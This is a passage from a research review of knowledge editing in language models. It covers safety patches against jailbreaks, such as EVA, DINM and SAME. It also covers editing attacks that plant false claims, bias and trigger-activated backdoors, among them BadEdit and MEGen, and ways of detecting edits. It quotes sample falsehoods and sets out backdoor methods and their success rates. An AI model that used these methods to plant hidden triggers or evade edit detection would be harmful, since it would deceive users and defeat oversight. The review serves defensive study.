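For the last part of the study, the team translated 100 test cases into eight languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Bengali and Malay. DINM again worked well on Qwen2-7B. In English, the number of unsafe answers fell from 84 to 7, and an edit made in English left 3 unsafe answers in Chinese. On the other models, DINM did much worse, especially in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Hindi.

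Before editing with FT-M, 86 of Qwen2-7B's Chinese answers were unsafe. Editing in Chinese reduced this only to 82, while editing in English reduced it to 41. Dong and colleagues write that FT-M's effects show little sign of carrying over between languages, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 41. The discrepancy may arise partly because their main charts also count repetition as a failure.

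Two human annotators agreed with the automatic safety judgements at least 95% of the time, so those judgements seem reliable. But the samples are small, and the study doesn't explain why Qwen2-7B is so much more robust than the other models. Its successor, Qwen3-8B, was one of the models that broke down under repeated edits, so newer models won't necessarily be easier to repair.

### EVA and resistance to jailbreaks

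The most encouraging results come from *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which returns to the algebra of ROME and MEMIT. The papers introducing DINM and ToxEdit had both ruled out ROME and MEMIT for safety because harmful requests lack a clear subject. EVA treats the harmful word as the subject. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise a request in many ways but must still mention the harmful concept, such as hacking.

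The method first has GPT-4o pick out the harmful word in each request and collects various sentences containing it. It averages the model's internal activity at that word over the sentences, which gives a key k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", with a KL penalty that holds answers to harmless queries steady. Finally it writes all the pairs into the weights with MEMIT's formula:

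W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

Here the columns of K are the keys, the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and C summarises the keys that ordinary text uses, as in ROME. With a single key k, the edit moves the output for k a fraction a/(1 + a) of the way to the refusal, where a = kᵀC⁻¹k. If ordinary text seldom uses the key's direction, a is large and the output moves nearly all the way (90% for a = 9), whereas frequent use makes a small and the output moves less. In practice, EVA spreads the change over several layers.

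Yi Wang and colleagues tested this on five chat models with four sets of harmful requests and three automated ways of generating jailbreaks. They first generated attacks against the original model and tried them on the edited one. Then they generated new attacks against the edited model, which is a fairer test because a real attacker would be targeting that model. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded and the scores on MT-Bench, which rates chat quality out of 10.

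| Model | Attacks on original | Same attacks on edited | New attacks on edited | Chat score before | Chat score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Llama2-7B | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.79 | 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 8.82 | 8.48 |

These are big improvements, and they mostly survive the new attacks. The fairer test matters for Qwen2.5, though, where the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 11.3%. Someone who tried ten different requests would have a decent chance of getting one through. The new attacks used the same settings as the old ones, and nobody designed an attack around how EVA works, for instance by trying to avoid the words it had edited.

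EVA lowered chat quality a little on four of the five models, which compares well with the alternatives. Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, stopped attacks on Vicuna almost as well as EVA but cut the chat score to 5.25. EVA was also faster, taking 0.4 hours on one graphics processor compared with 1.0.

An edit tied to the word "hack" seems most likely to damage answers to harmless requests that contain it, such as how to tell whether someone has hacked an email account. The paper's listed tests of text models cover general chat, school mathematics, film-review sentiment and so on, but none targets such requests, which is an important gap. The paper's results on models that also read images suggest the worry is reasonable. In those models, EVA edits the part of the image most closely linked to the harmful word. Editing one such part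 left one model's general score unchanged at about 69, but editing two lowered it to 45.4 and editing three to 19.7.

EVA is designed to make the model give a single stock refusal. When Yi Wang and colleagues instead asked for refusals that explained themselves and fitted the request, one type of attack still succeeded 21.3% of the time on Llama3.1, compared with 0.8% for the stock refusal. They attribute this partly to how few parameters the edit changes. EVA also depends on correctly identifying the harmful words. When Llama2-7B identified them instead of GPT-4o, the edited Llama2's chat score dropped from 6.31 to 5.39.

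The text experiments don't show whether EVA beats DINM and ToxEdit, because they include neither method and use different benchmarks. Yi Wang's team used an automatic classifier to judge whether an attack succeeded, and pseudo-detoxification can pass this kind of test. The good chat scores make a general breakdown unlikely, but the edited models could still be answering the attacks with gibberish. The team says that EVA suits rapid, repeated patching of new vulnerabilities, but the main experiments don't test a series of patches, the setting in which Dong and colleagues saw DINM fail.

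### What ordinary edits do to safety

The edits discussed so far were meant to make a model safer. A maintainer who only wants to update some facts could accidentally make it less safe.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the methods of the time preserved a model's general abilities for only a few dozen edits, and that editing weakened safety even in safety-trained models. Larger models and those tuned to follow instructions held up better. Hazra and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, found that adding accurate information could also make a model behave unsafely, both on the topic of the edit and on others. Their edits concerned hazardous subjects, so we can infer little from them about harmless edits, such as updating the name of a president.

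Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *SAME*. They applied long runs of edits using false but harmless facts from CounterFact, then asked the model malicious questions. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers that were unsafe, which was 12.3% before any editing. NSE is a locate-then-edit method that changes selected neurons, and SAME is the team's own method.

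| Number of edits | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | NSE | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| 2,500 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 12.6 |

Harmless edits can therefore erode safety, but slowly. There was almost no change after 500 edits, and MEMIT's increase after 2,500 was under three percentage points. AlphaEdit did worst. It was designed to preserve existing knowledge, but it apparently doesn't protect safety training.

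The dip in AlphaEdit's last row is probably a sign of damage rather than improved safety. Jiayi Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had become less capable in general, and a model that can't answer properly can't give a useful harmful answer. They measured unsafe answers with the SafeEdit classifier, so Dong and colleagues' warning about gibberish also applies here. If the classifier labelled some of the broken answers as safe, the figures understate the damage from long runs of edits.

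The damage was worse on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With AlphaEdit, unsafe answers rose from 8.0% after 500 edits to 15.6% after 3,000. By 3,500, the model no longer produced usable output, so Jiayi Wang and colleagues could not report a safety score. The standard editing scores barely reflected this collapse. AlphaEdit's reliability was still 86.5%, the same as at 3,000 edits. This is possible because CounterFact only checks whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which a model can do even if it can't write a sentence.

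SAME tries to prevent the erosion by building safety into the edit. The team takes malicious questions and runs each one through the model twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse. They then fit a linear map T that turns the first kind of hidden state into the second. For any hidden state h, the vector

d = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

points from complying towards refusing. When SAME searches for the change Δ that will produce a new fact, it maximizes

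log P(new answer) + α⟨Δ, d⟩,

so among changes that install the fact about equally well, it prefers those that lean towards refusal. It also keeps the weight update away from directions that the model uses for ordinary text or for harmful questions it already refuses.

On Llama 3, SAME kept unsafe answers at or below 12.6% throughout, but it damaged neighbouring facts more than MEMIT did (scoring 66.8 against MEMIT's 74.3 after 2,500 edits). On Qwen3-4B, SAME did better than MEMIT on both measures, with 5.8% unsafe answers after 3,500 edits and slightly better scores on neighbouring facts.

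The same paper also tests deliberate attacks, in which some of the edits are malicious, and unsafe answers then rise much faster. The accidental effect matters to a maintainer because nobody would be looking for it. A team that corrects a few facts a day would reach 2,000 edits in a year or two, and each correction would look fine on its own.

### Whether the model has changed or only its answer to the test

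All these results depend on asking the edited model questions and reading its answers. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* examines whether a correct answer shows that the edit has changed what the model stores. The study edited facts, tested them in the usual way, and then tested the same facts with multiple-choice questions in which the model had to assess the options itself.

In one example, the edited model gave the new answer, "DC Universe", when prompted normally, but returned to its old answer, "New Gods", when given the options. The researchers call this surface compliance and found it to be widespread among current editing methods, including ones with high benchmark scores.

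This may not be a new problem, since a multiple-choice question could be seen as just another rewording, and edits often fail to generalise. Perhaps the model now stores both answers, and which one it gives depends on the form of the question. Either way, a maintainer should worry, because if the old answer is still in the model, some way of asking will retrieve it, and people who write jailbreaks look for unusual ways of asking.

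Anthropic similarly writes, of its work on how deeply models absorb implanted facts, that editing must produce "true belief edits, not just surface-level changes" to be useful for safety. Besides the indirect tasks and debates that Slocum and colleagues used, that work also checks whether the model's internal activity represents an implanted falsehood in the same way as something it learned in training. A test like this would be useful for safety patches. The closest existing one is DINM's toxicity probe, with its 2.72% result.

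Still, the comparison with facts has limits. A refusal is a behaviour, so a safety patch only needs to change what the model does. It doesn't matter if a chatbot still "knows" how to make a poison as long as it never tells anyone. Surface compliance is a problem for a safety patch only because attackers keep finding new wordings, languages and formats.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* also reports that when the same memories were edited repeatedly, traces of earlier edits built up and made it permanently harder to return the model to a previous state. It would therefore be much safer for maintainers to save a copy of the weights before each patch, and restore it if the patch has side effects, than to try to cancel the patch with another edit.

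### What a safety patch can be trusted to do

A developer can now edit a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters so that most known jailbreaks fail. This takes under half an hour of computing and slightly reduces chat quality. It is a real improvement on 2024, and may be well suited to stopping a newly discovered attack that is spreading online. EVA is the best evidence for this, but it comes from the team that invented the method, so an independent test would help.

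The patch can't be the only protection. After EVA, about one new attack in nine still worked on three of the five models. That failure rate may be acceptable when the output would only be embarrassing, but it clearly isn't for help with a weapon, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep trying until an attack works.

There is also little reason to trust a series of safety patches. The idea comes from ordinary software, where developers release one fix after another for years. The only study here that applied safety edits one by one stopped at ten, and five of its six models had developed problems by then. Until someone shows that a longer series works, it would be wiser to collect the unsafe cases and fix them all at once in a clean copy of the original model, as EVA does. SAME's results suggest doing this for factual updates too, once there are thousands of them.

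Before releasing a patched model, a developer should at least read a sample of its refusals, try harmless requests that sound dangerous, test it in the languages its users speak, and run new attacks against it. Each of these checks exposed a failure that an earlier paper's scores had hidden or missed. None requires many resources for models of this size.

The biggest unknown may be whether these results hold for larger models. The safety repairs by DINM, ToxEdit and EVA all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the accidental damage from long runs of edits appeared in models with 4 and 8 billion. The largest model in any of these experiments, Qwen2.5-14B, which SAME used mainly to study malicious edits, is far smaller than the strongest models in use today. Li and colleagues found that editing damages larger models less, which is encouraging, but a model that is harder to damage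 might also be harder to repair with a small edit.

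## How well editing plants misinformation, bias and backdoors

Attack studies mostly use models about the same size as those in repair studies, and some of the same editing methods. Researchers report very high success rates for attacks, sometimes 100%, but the rates often fall when tests go beyond the planted answer.

### Planting false claims

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, introduced the term "editing attack" and built a dataset, EditAttack, to test two kinds of attack, misinformation and bias. For misinformation, they had a language model write false claims, which people and other models then checked. Some of the claims contradict common sense, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others use rare terms from medicine, biology, chemistry, physics or geology. One of these false claims is that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede the insulation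 of nerve fibres.

The team planted these claims in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Alpaca, Vicuna and two versions of Mistral. They used ROME, single-layer fine-tuning, and ICE, the simple in-context method. They then asked each model a direct question, a reworded question, and a question that tested an implication of the claim, for instance by calling vaccines "immunizations". The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer, as an average percentage across all five. Before editing, no model gave it more than 12% of the time on any of these tests.

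| Method | Common sense: direct | Common sense: reworded | Common sense: implication | Specialist: direct | Specialist: reworded | Specialist: implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| ICE | 92.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones. This holds overall, but with ROME the difference on reworded questions was only one point, and on Alpaca and Vicuna the specialist claims did slightly better on the direct question. The big gap is in the test of implications. Perhaps a model links vaccines strongly with immunizations but links rare technical terms only weakly with their synonyms, so a claim planted about a technical term doesn't spread.

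Results also varied a lot between models. ROME planted 90% of the common-sense claims in Llama 3 but only 45% in Alpaca. Fine-tuning planted 78% in Alpaca but 29% in the older version of Mistral. An attacker who can try several methods on a model before releasing it would probably do better than the averages.

ICE did best on average, but it works only through the prompt. The ROME and fine-tuning rows are the relevant ones for someone who downloads an edited model. In those rows, the planted answer appeared for fewer than half of the reworded questions.

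A planted answer can also fail to last as the model keeps writing. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse what two models said about the recorded political positions of American public figures. Their benchmark has 2,178 positions held by 261 people. They tested eight methods, including ROME, several forms of fine-tuning, and methods that change a model's internal activity while it runs.

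An answer scored 0 if it didn't clearly state the planted position, 1 if it stated the position with no evidence or with evidence that didn't support it, and 2 if it gave evidence that did. The edited models often stated the planted position without supporting it. For example, a Mistral model edited with ROME stated that Kamala Harris supported an absolute right to own guns, then called this misleading and described her work on gun control. Checking only for the planted position would count this answer as a success, even though anyone who read all of it would see that something was wrong.

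This weakness may not last. Cao and colleagues found that an edited model could produce matching evidence when asked, and they then developed a version of the attack that made models supply it unprompted.

### What one biased sentence does to other answers

For their experiments on bias, Chen and colleagues used scenarios from BBQ, an existing test in which the model often lacks the information to answer. In one, a girl and a boy have joined a maths class, and the model must give the gender of the poor performer. The right answer is "unknown", which the edit replaces with "female".

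ROME reliably made the models give stereotyped answers. Averaged over the five models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 34.4% to 92.8% for gender and from 29.6% to 92.6% for race. When the team reworded the gender questions, the average after editing was only 49.6%. The samples are small, since the percentages are consistent with about 25 sentences on gender and 27 on race.

Chen and colleagues also claim that planting one biased sentence makes a model more biased in general. They planted stereotyped sentences in Llama 3 one at a time, covering gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability, and measured bias in all five areas after each edit. They averaged the results over five sentences of each kind. ROME and fine-tuning raised bias scores in areas other than the one edited, while ICE had much less effect. For example, a sentence about gender edited in with ROME also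 raised the scores for race, religion and sexual orientation. They call this a catastrophic effect on fairness.

The scoring allows a milder explanation, because it counts "unknown" as unbiased and any answer that names a group as biased. The edit teaches the model to name someone when the evidence doesn't support it, so the model may just have become more likely to guess. That would raise the bias score in every area, even if half of the guesses went against the stereotype. The change would still be harmful, but it would be different from a model becoming racist after learning a sexist sentence. Counting how many guesses follow the stereotype and how many go against it would help to tell the two apart.

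Chen and colleagues measured stealth by testing Llama 3 on yes-or-no questions, factual questions, mathematics and textual inference before and after a single edit. No malicious edit changed any score by more than 1.3 points. The largest drop overall, 2.5 points on the yes-or-no questions, came from ROME edits that corrected errors. The team concludes that users would struggle to tell an attacked model from an unedited one, or a malicious edit from a well-meant one.

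That conclusion holds for someone who runs only those four tests. But if editing in one biased sentence raises bias scores in several areas, a user who ran a bias test on both the original and the edited model would have a good chance of noticing the change.

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks*, report that a single edit can weaken refusals across a whole category of harmful requests, rather than affecting a cluster of related facts. However, the newest model they tested was much more resistant.

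### Backdoors in 2024 and since

The two best-known papers on planting backdoors by editing date from 2024. *BadEdit* reports the more impressive figures, mostly on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were already old models. Its attack used 15 examples and changed about 2 to 3% of the weights. It took 120 seconds on GPT-2 XL, which is the figure Youssef and colleagues quote, and 380 seconds on GPT-J.

The team measured how often an input containing the trigger produced the response the attacker wanted. They then trained the models further on clean data, as an unsuspecting user might, and measured again. The table shows both results as percentages. The further training used data from the same task for the first two rows and general instruction data for the last two.

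| Task | GPT-2 XL, at first | GPT-2 XL, after training | GPT-J, at first | GPT-J, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 89.34 |
| Sorting news by topic | 99.95 | 99.91 | 100.00 | 85.13 |
| Completing a fact | 99.84 | 99.92 | 99.97 | 99.85 |
| Giving an opinion | 96.40 | 82.50 | 96.92 | 84.39 |

In smaller tests on Falcon and Llama models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the attack succeeded at least 91.6% of the time. Larger models seemed to need more examples.

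Performance on normal inputs fell by less than 1% in the main experiments. Some of this evidence is weak, because GPT-2 XL judged only 57.8% of film reviews correctly to begin with, and guessing would get about half right, so it had little accuracy to lose. In a better test, the model was first shown a few worked examples, and its accuracy barely changed, from 86.12% to 86.08%. Scores on two unrelated question-answering tests also held steady.

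The backdoor was sensitive to small changes in the task. When the researchers asked for the label "Bad" instead of "Negative", its success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 61% on GPT-2 XL and 58% on GPT-J. They also acknowledge that the tasks and targets they tested were simple. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* still lists more complex text generation as an open question for this attack.

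In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) wanted a backdoored model to carry out the user's task while adding harmful content, so that the answer would read naturally. In one test, the edited model summarised an article about a former baseball player and then added that he was dangerous and should be arrested.

The backdoor attack used 5 to 30 examples and took 37 to 243 seconds on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. It succeeded almost every time on film reviews and news topics, and 91.6% to 98.0% of the time on summaries. Without the trigger, the harmful content appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. After further training on clean data, the backdoor still worked 92% to 98% of the time.

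A few results are much worse than these. When the task was to find names in a text, the attack worked for places and organisations but failed almost completely for people. On factual questions, success dropped from about 94% to 62.8% when the team used 30 examples instead of 20. On a second model, Baichuan2, the edit cut accuracy on normal film reviews from 89.9% to 70.8%, which a user might well notice. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless say the attack performs well on that model.

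Their way of counting successes also favours the attack. They searched each answer for keywords, passed the failures to GPT-4, and then checked the remaining failures by hand. Nobody rechecked the apparent successes, so the later checks could only raise the success rate.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) retested the 2024 method, *BadEdit*, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* and got much less favourable results. They tried it on film reviews with three newer models, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. They then trained the models on clean film reviews, and then on programming and mathematics with some film reviews mixed in.

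| Model | Success at release (%) | After clean film reviews (%) | After the second round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49 | 53 | 55 |

Cui and colleagues read this as a weak backdoor that persists, but there may be no backdoor at all. The original attack made the model call film reviews negative, and if the test included reviews that really were negative, an unedited model would give that answer about half the time. Their results include no success rate for an unedited model, so it's hard to rule this out. The edit also visibly damaged the smallest model, whose accuracy on normal reviews was 70.2%, compared with about 90% when other methods planted the backdoor.

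This suggests that nobody should assume the near-perfect rates apply to today's models without testing. It doesn't prove that the 2024 results were wrong, because the team was presenting a rival attack and had little reason to tune an old one for new models.

### How false claims spread between agents

An edited model may also influence models that nobody has edited. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, simulated a group chat with five agents, each with its own personality and hobbies. One had been edited to hold a falsehood. The agents took turns for three rounds and could all see every message. The attacker couldn't control any agent's prompt, a restriction meant to mimic conditions on a platform that hosts agents from different developers.

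The experiments used Vicuna, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The false claims came from CounterFact and zsRE, 1,000 from each, and a second version of each set replaced the false answers with insulting or harmful ones. The falsehoods spread to the other agents, and the effect grew as the conversation went on. The harmful versions spread slightly less well. The edited agent's score on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed about the same.

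The researchers first fine-tuned the agent to write long answers full of evidence so that it would be more persuasive, and then used ROME to plant the falsehood. They credit the fine-tuning with a gain of 15 to 20% on Vicuna, so the main result reflects both fine-tuning and editing.

Their preliminary experiment may be more informative because it shows how easily these models accept a false claim. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact questions on which an unedited model gave the false answer.

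| Model | No claim in the prompt | False claim stated | False claim with evidence invented by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.5 | 47.7 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4 | 75.7 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0 | 96.0 | 96.7 |

Gemma repeated nearly anything it was told. A message from the edited agent affects the agents that receive it much as an in-context edit would, and any other source of confidently worded false messages could have the same effect. Weight editing matters here mainly because it lets an attacker produce those messages when the platform controls the prompts.

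Ju and colleagues also let some unedited agents store the chat and search it later. These agents kept giving false answers after the conversation ended and the edited agent was gone. This seems the most worrying result, since deleting the edited agent would not remove its claims from other agents' records.

The simulation made it easier than usual for falsehoods to spread, because the platform told the agents to discuss the fact that the attacker had changed. In ordinary use, a planted falsehood about one athlete's sport might not come up for months, and an agent with a search engine could look it up.

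### Planted facts in multi-step questions

The most recent broad test, *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), combines four earlier datasets, including EditAttack, and sorts them into three categories of risk: misinformation (5,936 items), safety violations (800) and bias (127). Safety violations are edits that lead a model to give unsafe answers.

The benchmark adds a test of whether a planted fact affects the model's reasoning. If an attacker edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, a single-step question asks which city it is in, and a multi-step question might ask who is president of the country where it stands. The table shows results for misinformation, averaged over Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The WISE method keeps its edits in a separate copy of some of the model's weights.

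| Method | Planted answer given (%) | Unrelated answers unchanged (%) | Multi-step answers that fit the planted fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.2 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| MEMIT | 87.0 | 41.0 | 17.9 |
| IKE | 75.0 | 61.7 | 36.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 100.0 | 37.2 |

ROME almost always planted the answer but hardly affected the reasoning, since the multi-step figure was already 18.0% before editing. A fifth method, which edits individual neurons, planted nothing.

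The success rates are probably too high, because the unedited models already matched the planted answer 21 to 24% of the time. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, unedited models seldom did so on direct questions. Mao and colleagues also write that in-context methods consistently beat changes to the weights, but this depends on counting WISE as an in-context method. IKE, which unlike WISE works through the prompt, planted fewer answers than ROME on all three models.

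They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, using methods that don't change the weights. They call all three models closed-source, although DeepSeek-R1's weights are public. With IKE, GPT-4 recalled 93.2% of the planted facts, but only 29.2% of its multi-step answers were consistent with them. A method designed for multi-step questions raised the share of consistent answers to 69.5%. With that method on DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 70.1% with a single edit to 46.0% with the full set of edits.

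Mao and colleagues interpret the stronger models' high scores as a sign of vulnerability, but stronger models may simply be better at using the information they receive. Huang and colleagues found that newer proprietary models resist bad in-context edits better. That finding is compatible with this interpretation, because safety training gives a model no obvious reason to reject a plausible statement about geography.

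As in the earlier studies, general ability hardly changed after a few malicious edits. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the benchmark's figures for bias edits on Llama 3 match those Chen and colleagues published in 2024 to the second decimal place, and its ROME and fine-tuning figures for unsafe edits match those of Huang and colleagues after rounding. Only the misinformation figures appear to be new, and in those ROME lowered each score by at most 1.3 points.

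The locality results also weaken the claim that the edits are stealthy. ROME changed more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same. A general test might not reveal these changes, but someone who compared the edited model with the original on related questions would quickly notice them.

The team trained a simple classifier that detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but it had to be trained for each editing method and did poorly on methods it wasn't trained on. Further prompting partly undid in-context edits, but not reliably. The team considers changes to the weights hard to undo without the original model.

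### How far these results apply to real attacks

Apart from the in-context tests on larger models, this evidence comes from small models. The largest model whose weights these teams edited to plant a falsehood, a bias or a backdoor had 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to test larger models and planned to test one with 70 billion. Slocum and colleagues did test a model of that size, and AlphaEdit implanted false claims in it poorly.

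It's unclear how model size would affect the results. A larger model stores more facts, so a single planted falsehood would conflict with more of them, and the model may be better at detecting the conflict partway through an answer. But it is also better at fabricating evidence, which could make the falsehood more convincing once the edit succeeds.

The weight-editing experiments also assume that the attacker has full access to the weights and that someone will use the altered model. Attackers do have this access to open-weight models, but none of the experiments tests whether people would use the model or believe its answers. Ju and colleagues come closest by measuring whether other agents accept a planted claim, but those agents accepted it far more readily than a careful reader would.

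The most serious limit is probably that the tests rely on short answers. "Microchips" is easy to count, but a person who asks what vaccines contain usually gets several paragraphs. Whenever researchers tested more than the planted answer, such as its implications, supporting evidence or multi-step questions, weight edits did much worse. The attacks can still do harm, because some readers look only at the first sentence, and a program that takes a one-word answer from a model would not process the contradiction that follows. On a loan application, for example, a backdoor would only have to change a yes to a no.

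### Whether attack and repair scores can be compared

Success rates for backdoors and safety patches measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether editing is better at harm than at repair. *BadEdit* reports 100% success, while DINM made only 74.0% of answers safe on one Mistral model. But the person using a backdoor writes the input and knows exactly which trigger to include, whereas people try to get past a safety patch.

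As DEPN's results on private data suggested, a repair needs a higher success rate than an attack, and a rough calculation shows how large the gap can be. ROME's common-sense falsehoods appeared for 48.6% of reworded questions. If each user asks once, nearly half of them see the falsehood, which might delight a propagandist. Now imagine a safety patch that blocks 48.6% of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times gets through with probability

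1 − 0.486⁵ ≈ 0.97.

Real attempts are not independent, because some wordings work on most models and others on hardly any, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Misinformation edits and detoxification also have different targets. Chen's misinformation tests replace one short answer with another, which is what ROME was built to do. Detoxification requires a new kind of behaviour across requests that may have no subject in common. Planting a false fact is most similar to correcting a fact, and the MEMIT paper found the two about equally easy.

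The May 2026 benchmark contains another such comparison, although the paper doesn't present it that way. One of its misinformation sets consists of false facts, and another consists of real changes in the world over time, which a maintainer would call updates. ROME installed both kinds easily in most of the models, but the updates carried over to multi-step questions far better than the false facts did.

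| Model | False facts: multi-step answers that fit (%) | Realistic updates: multi-step answers that fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 16.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.0 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3 | 43.8 |

Mao and colleagues suggest that knowledge is easier to edit into a model when it resembles a plausible change in the world. If so, repair has an advantage over attack that the usual scores don't measure, because true updates tend to fit the model's existing knowledge. An attacker could gain the same advantage by choosing a plausible false claim.

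The comparison is imperfect. The questions about updates may be easier, since about three quarters of them need only two steps, compared with 38% of those about false facts. Some of the newer models might also have learned the updates in training, though this is less likely for GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. A fairer test would take one set of facts, edit half of them to something false and correct the other half, then ask the same kinds of questions about both halves. It would need no new methods, and a small team could run it on the models these studies already use.

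## Whether edits can be detected, traced and reversed

Harmful edits are easy to make, but they would be a much less serious risk if people who download a model could find and undo them with little effort. Reversibility also matters to those who see editing as repair, because a safety patch helps only while it stays in the model. Much of the research comes from Paul Youssef's group, which also wrote the position paper on the risks of editing.

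### Comparing the file with the original

The simplest defence is to compare the digital fingerprints of the downloaded model and the publisher's original. If they differ, someone has altered the model. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) call this kind of check trivial in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*.

For a ROME edit, subtracting the original weights from the altered ones gives the update itself, a rank-one change to a single matrix, which ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce. Sun and colleagues' work on reverse-engineering edits suggests that an investigator could sometimes work out the edited fact from this difference. The user can also easily undo the edit by deleting the altered copy and downloading the original.

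More elaborate methods are therefore useful mainly when this comparison fails, which it does in several common situations. The publisher or one of its employees may have made the edit before release. The model may be a fine-tuned version, like the news summariser in the position paper, so many of its weights differ from the original for legitimate reasons. The original may never have been public, and people who use a model through an online service never see its weights. Even when the comparison works, it shows only that someone changed the model, and the change could be a repair.

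### Detecting an edited fact

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), from Youssef's group, introduced a way to check individual facts for edits. Editing tends to make a model unusually confident in the new answer, and the method relies mainly on this side effect. The team asks the model about a fact and records the hidden state at the last word of the prompt, along with the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next word. A simple classifier, trained on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, then decides whether the answer comes from the original training or from an edit.

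The team tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, a learned editor that can make many edits at once. The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of flagged facts that really were edits) with recall (the share of edits that the classifier flagged). In the "same data" columns, the training and test facts come from the same dataset. For the "new data" columns, the team trained the classifier on the other dataset and tested it on an instruction-tuned version of the model.

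| Method | Model | zsRE, same data | CounterFact, same data | zsRE, new data | CounterFact, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | 98.0 | 90.7 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 96.6 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 88.7 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 74.2 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 81.4 | 59.4 | – | – |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 72.5 | 53.6 | – | – |
| MALMEN | GPT-J | 76.0 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 25.9 |
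| MALMEN | GPT-2 XL | 70.4 | 67.7 | 62.1 | 6.8 |

If half of the test facts are edited, a classifier that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 66.7. Compared with that baseline, the method is good at finding ROME edits and fair at finding MEMIT edits. On CounterFact, it is close to useless for finding edits made by the two learned editors.

The most practical result is that a classifier trained on the base model also works on a fine-tuned version of it, which is one of the cases where comparing files fails. With ROME and zsRE on GPT-2 XL, for example, it scored 95%, compared with 96.6% on the base model. But when the dataset changed as well, the MALMEN score on CounterFact fell as low as 6.8.

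Even where the classifier scored well, it would raise many false alarms in practice, because most facts in a real model are unedited. For ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact, precision was 91.2% and recall was 90.2%. If half of the test facts were edited, the classifier wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the unedited ones. At those rates, if a hospital checked 10,000 facts, 10 of them edited, it would find about 9 of the edits and get roughly 870 false alarms.

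The hospital would also need to guess which facts to check and which editing method the attacker used. The team assumed the method was known. It left for later work whether a classifier trained on one editing method can detect edits made by another method or by fine-tuning.

### Telling harmful edits from harmless ones

An edited fact may be a correction, so Li and colleagues tried to identify the type of edit. Their benchmark has four harmful types (misinformation, offensive content, bias and bad advice on how to behave), one harmless type (factual updates), and some unedited questions. They edited four models using FT-M (a fine-tuning method), GRACE and UnKE. They then trained eight classifiers. Some used the model's hidden states, and the others used only the question, the answer and, in some cases, the output probabilities, which many online services provide.

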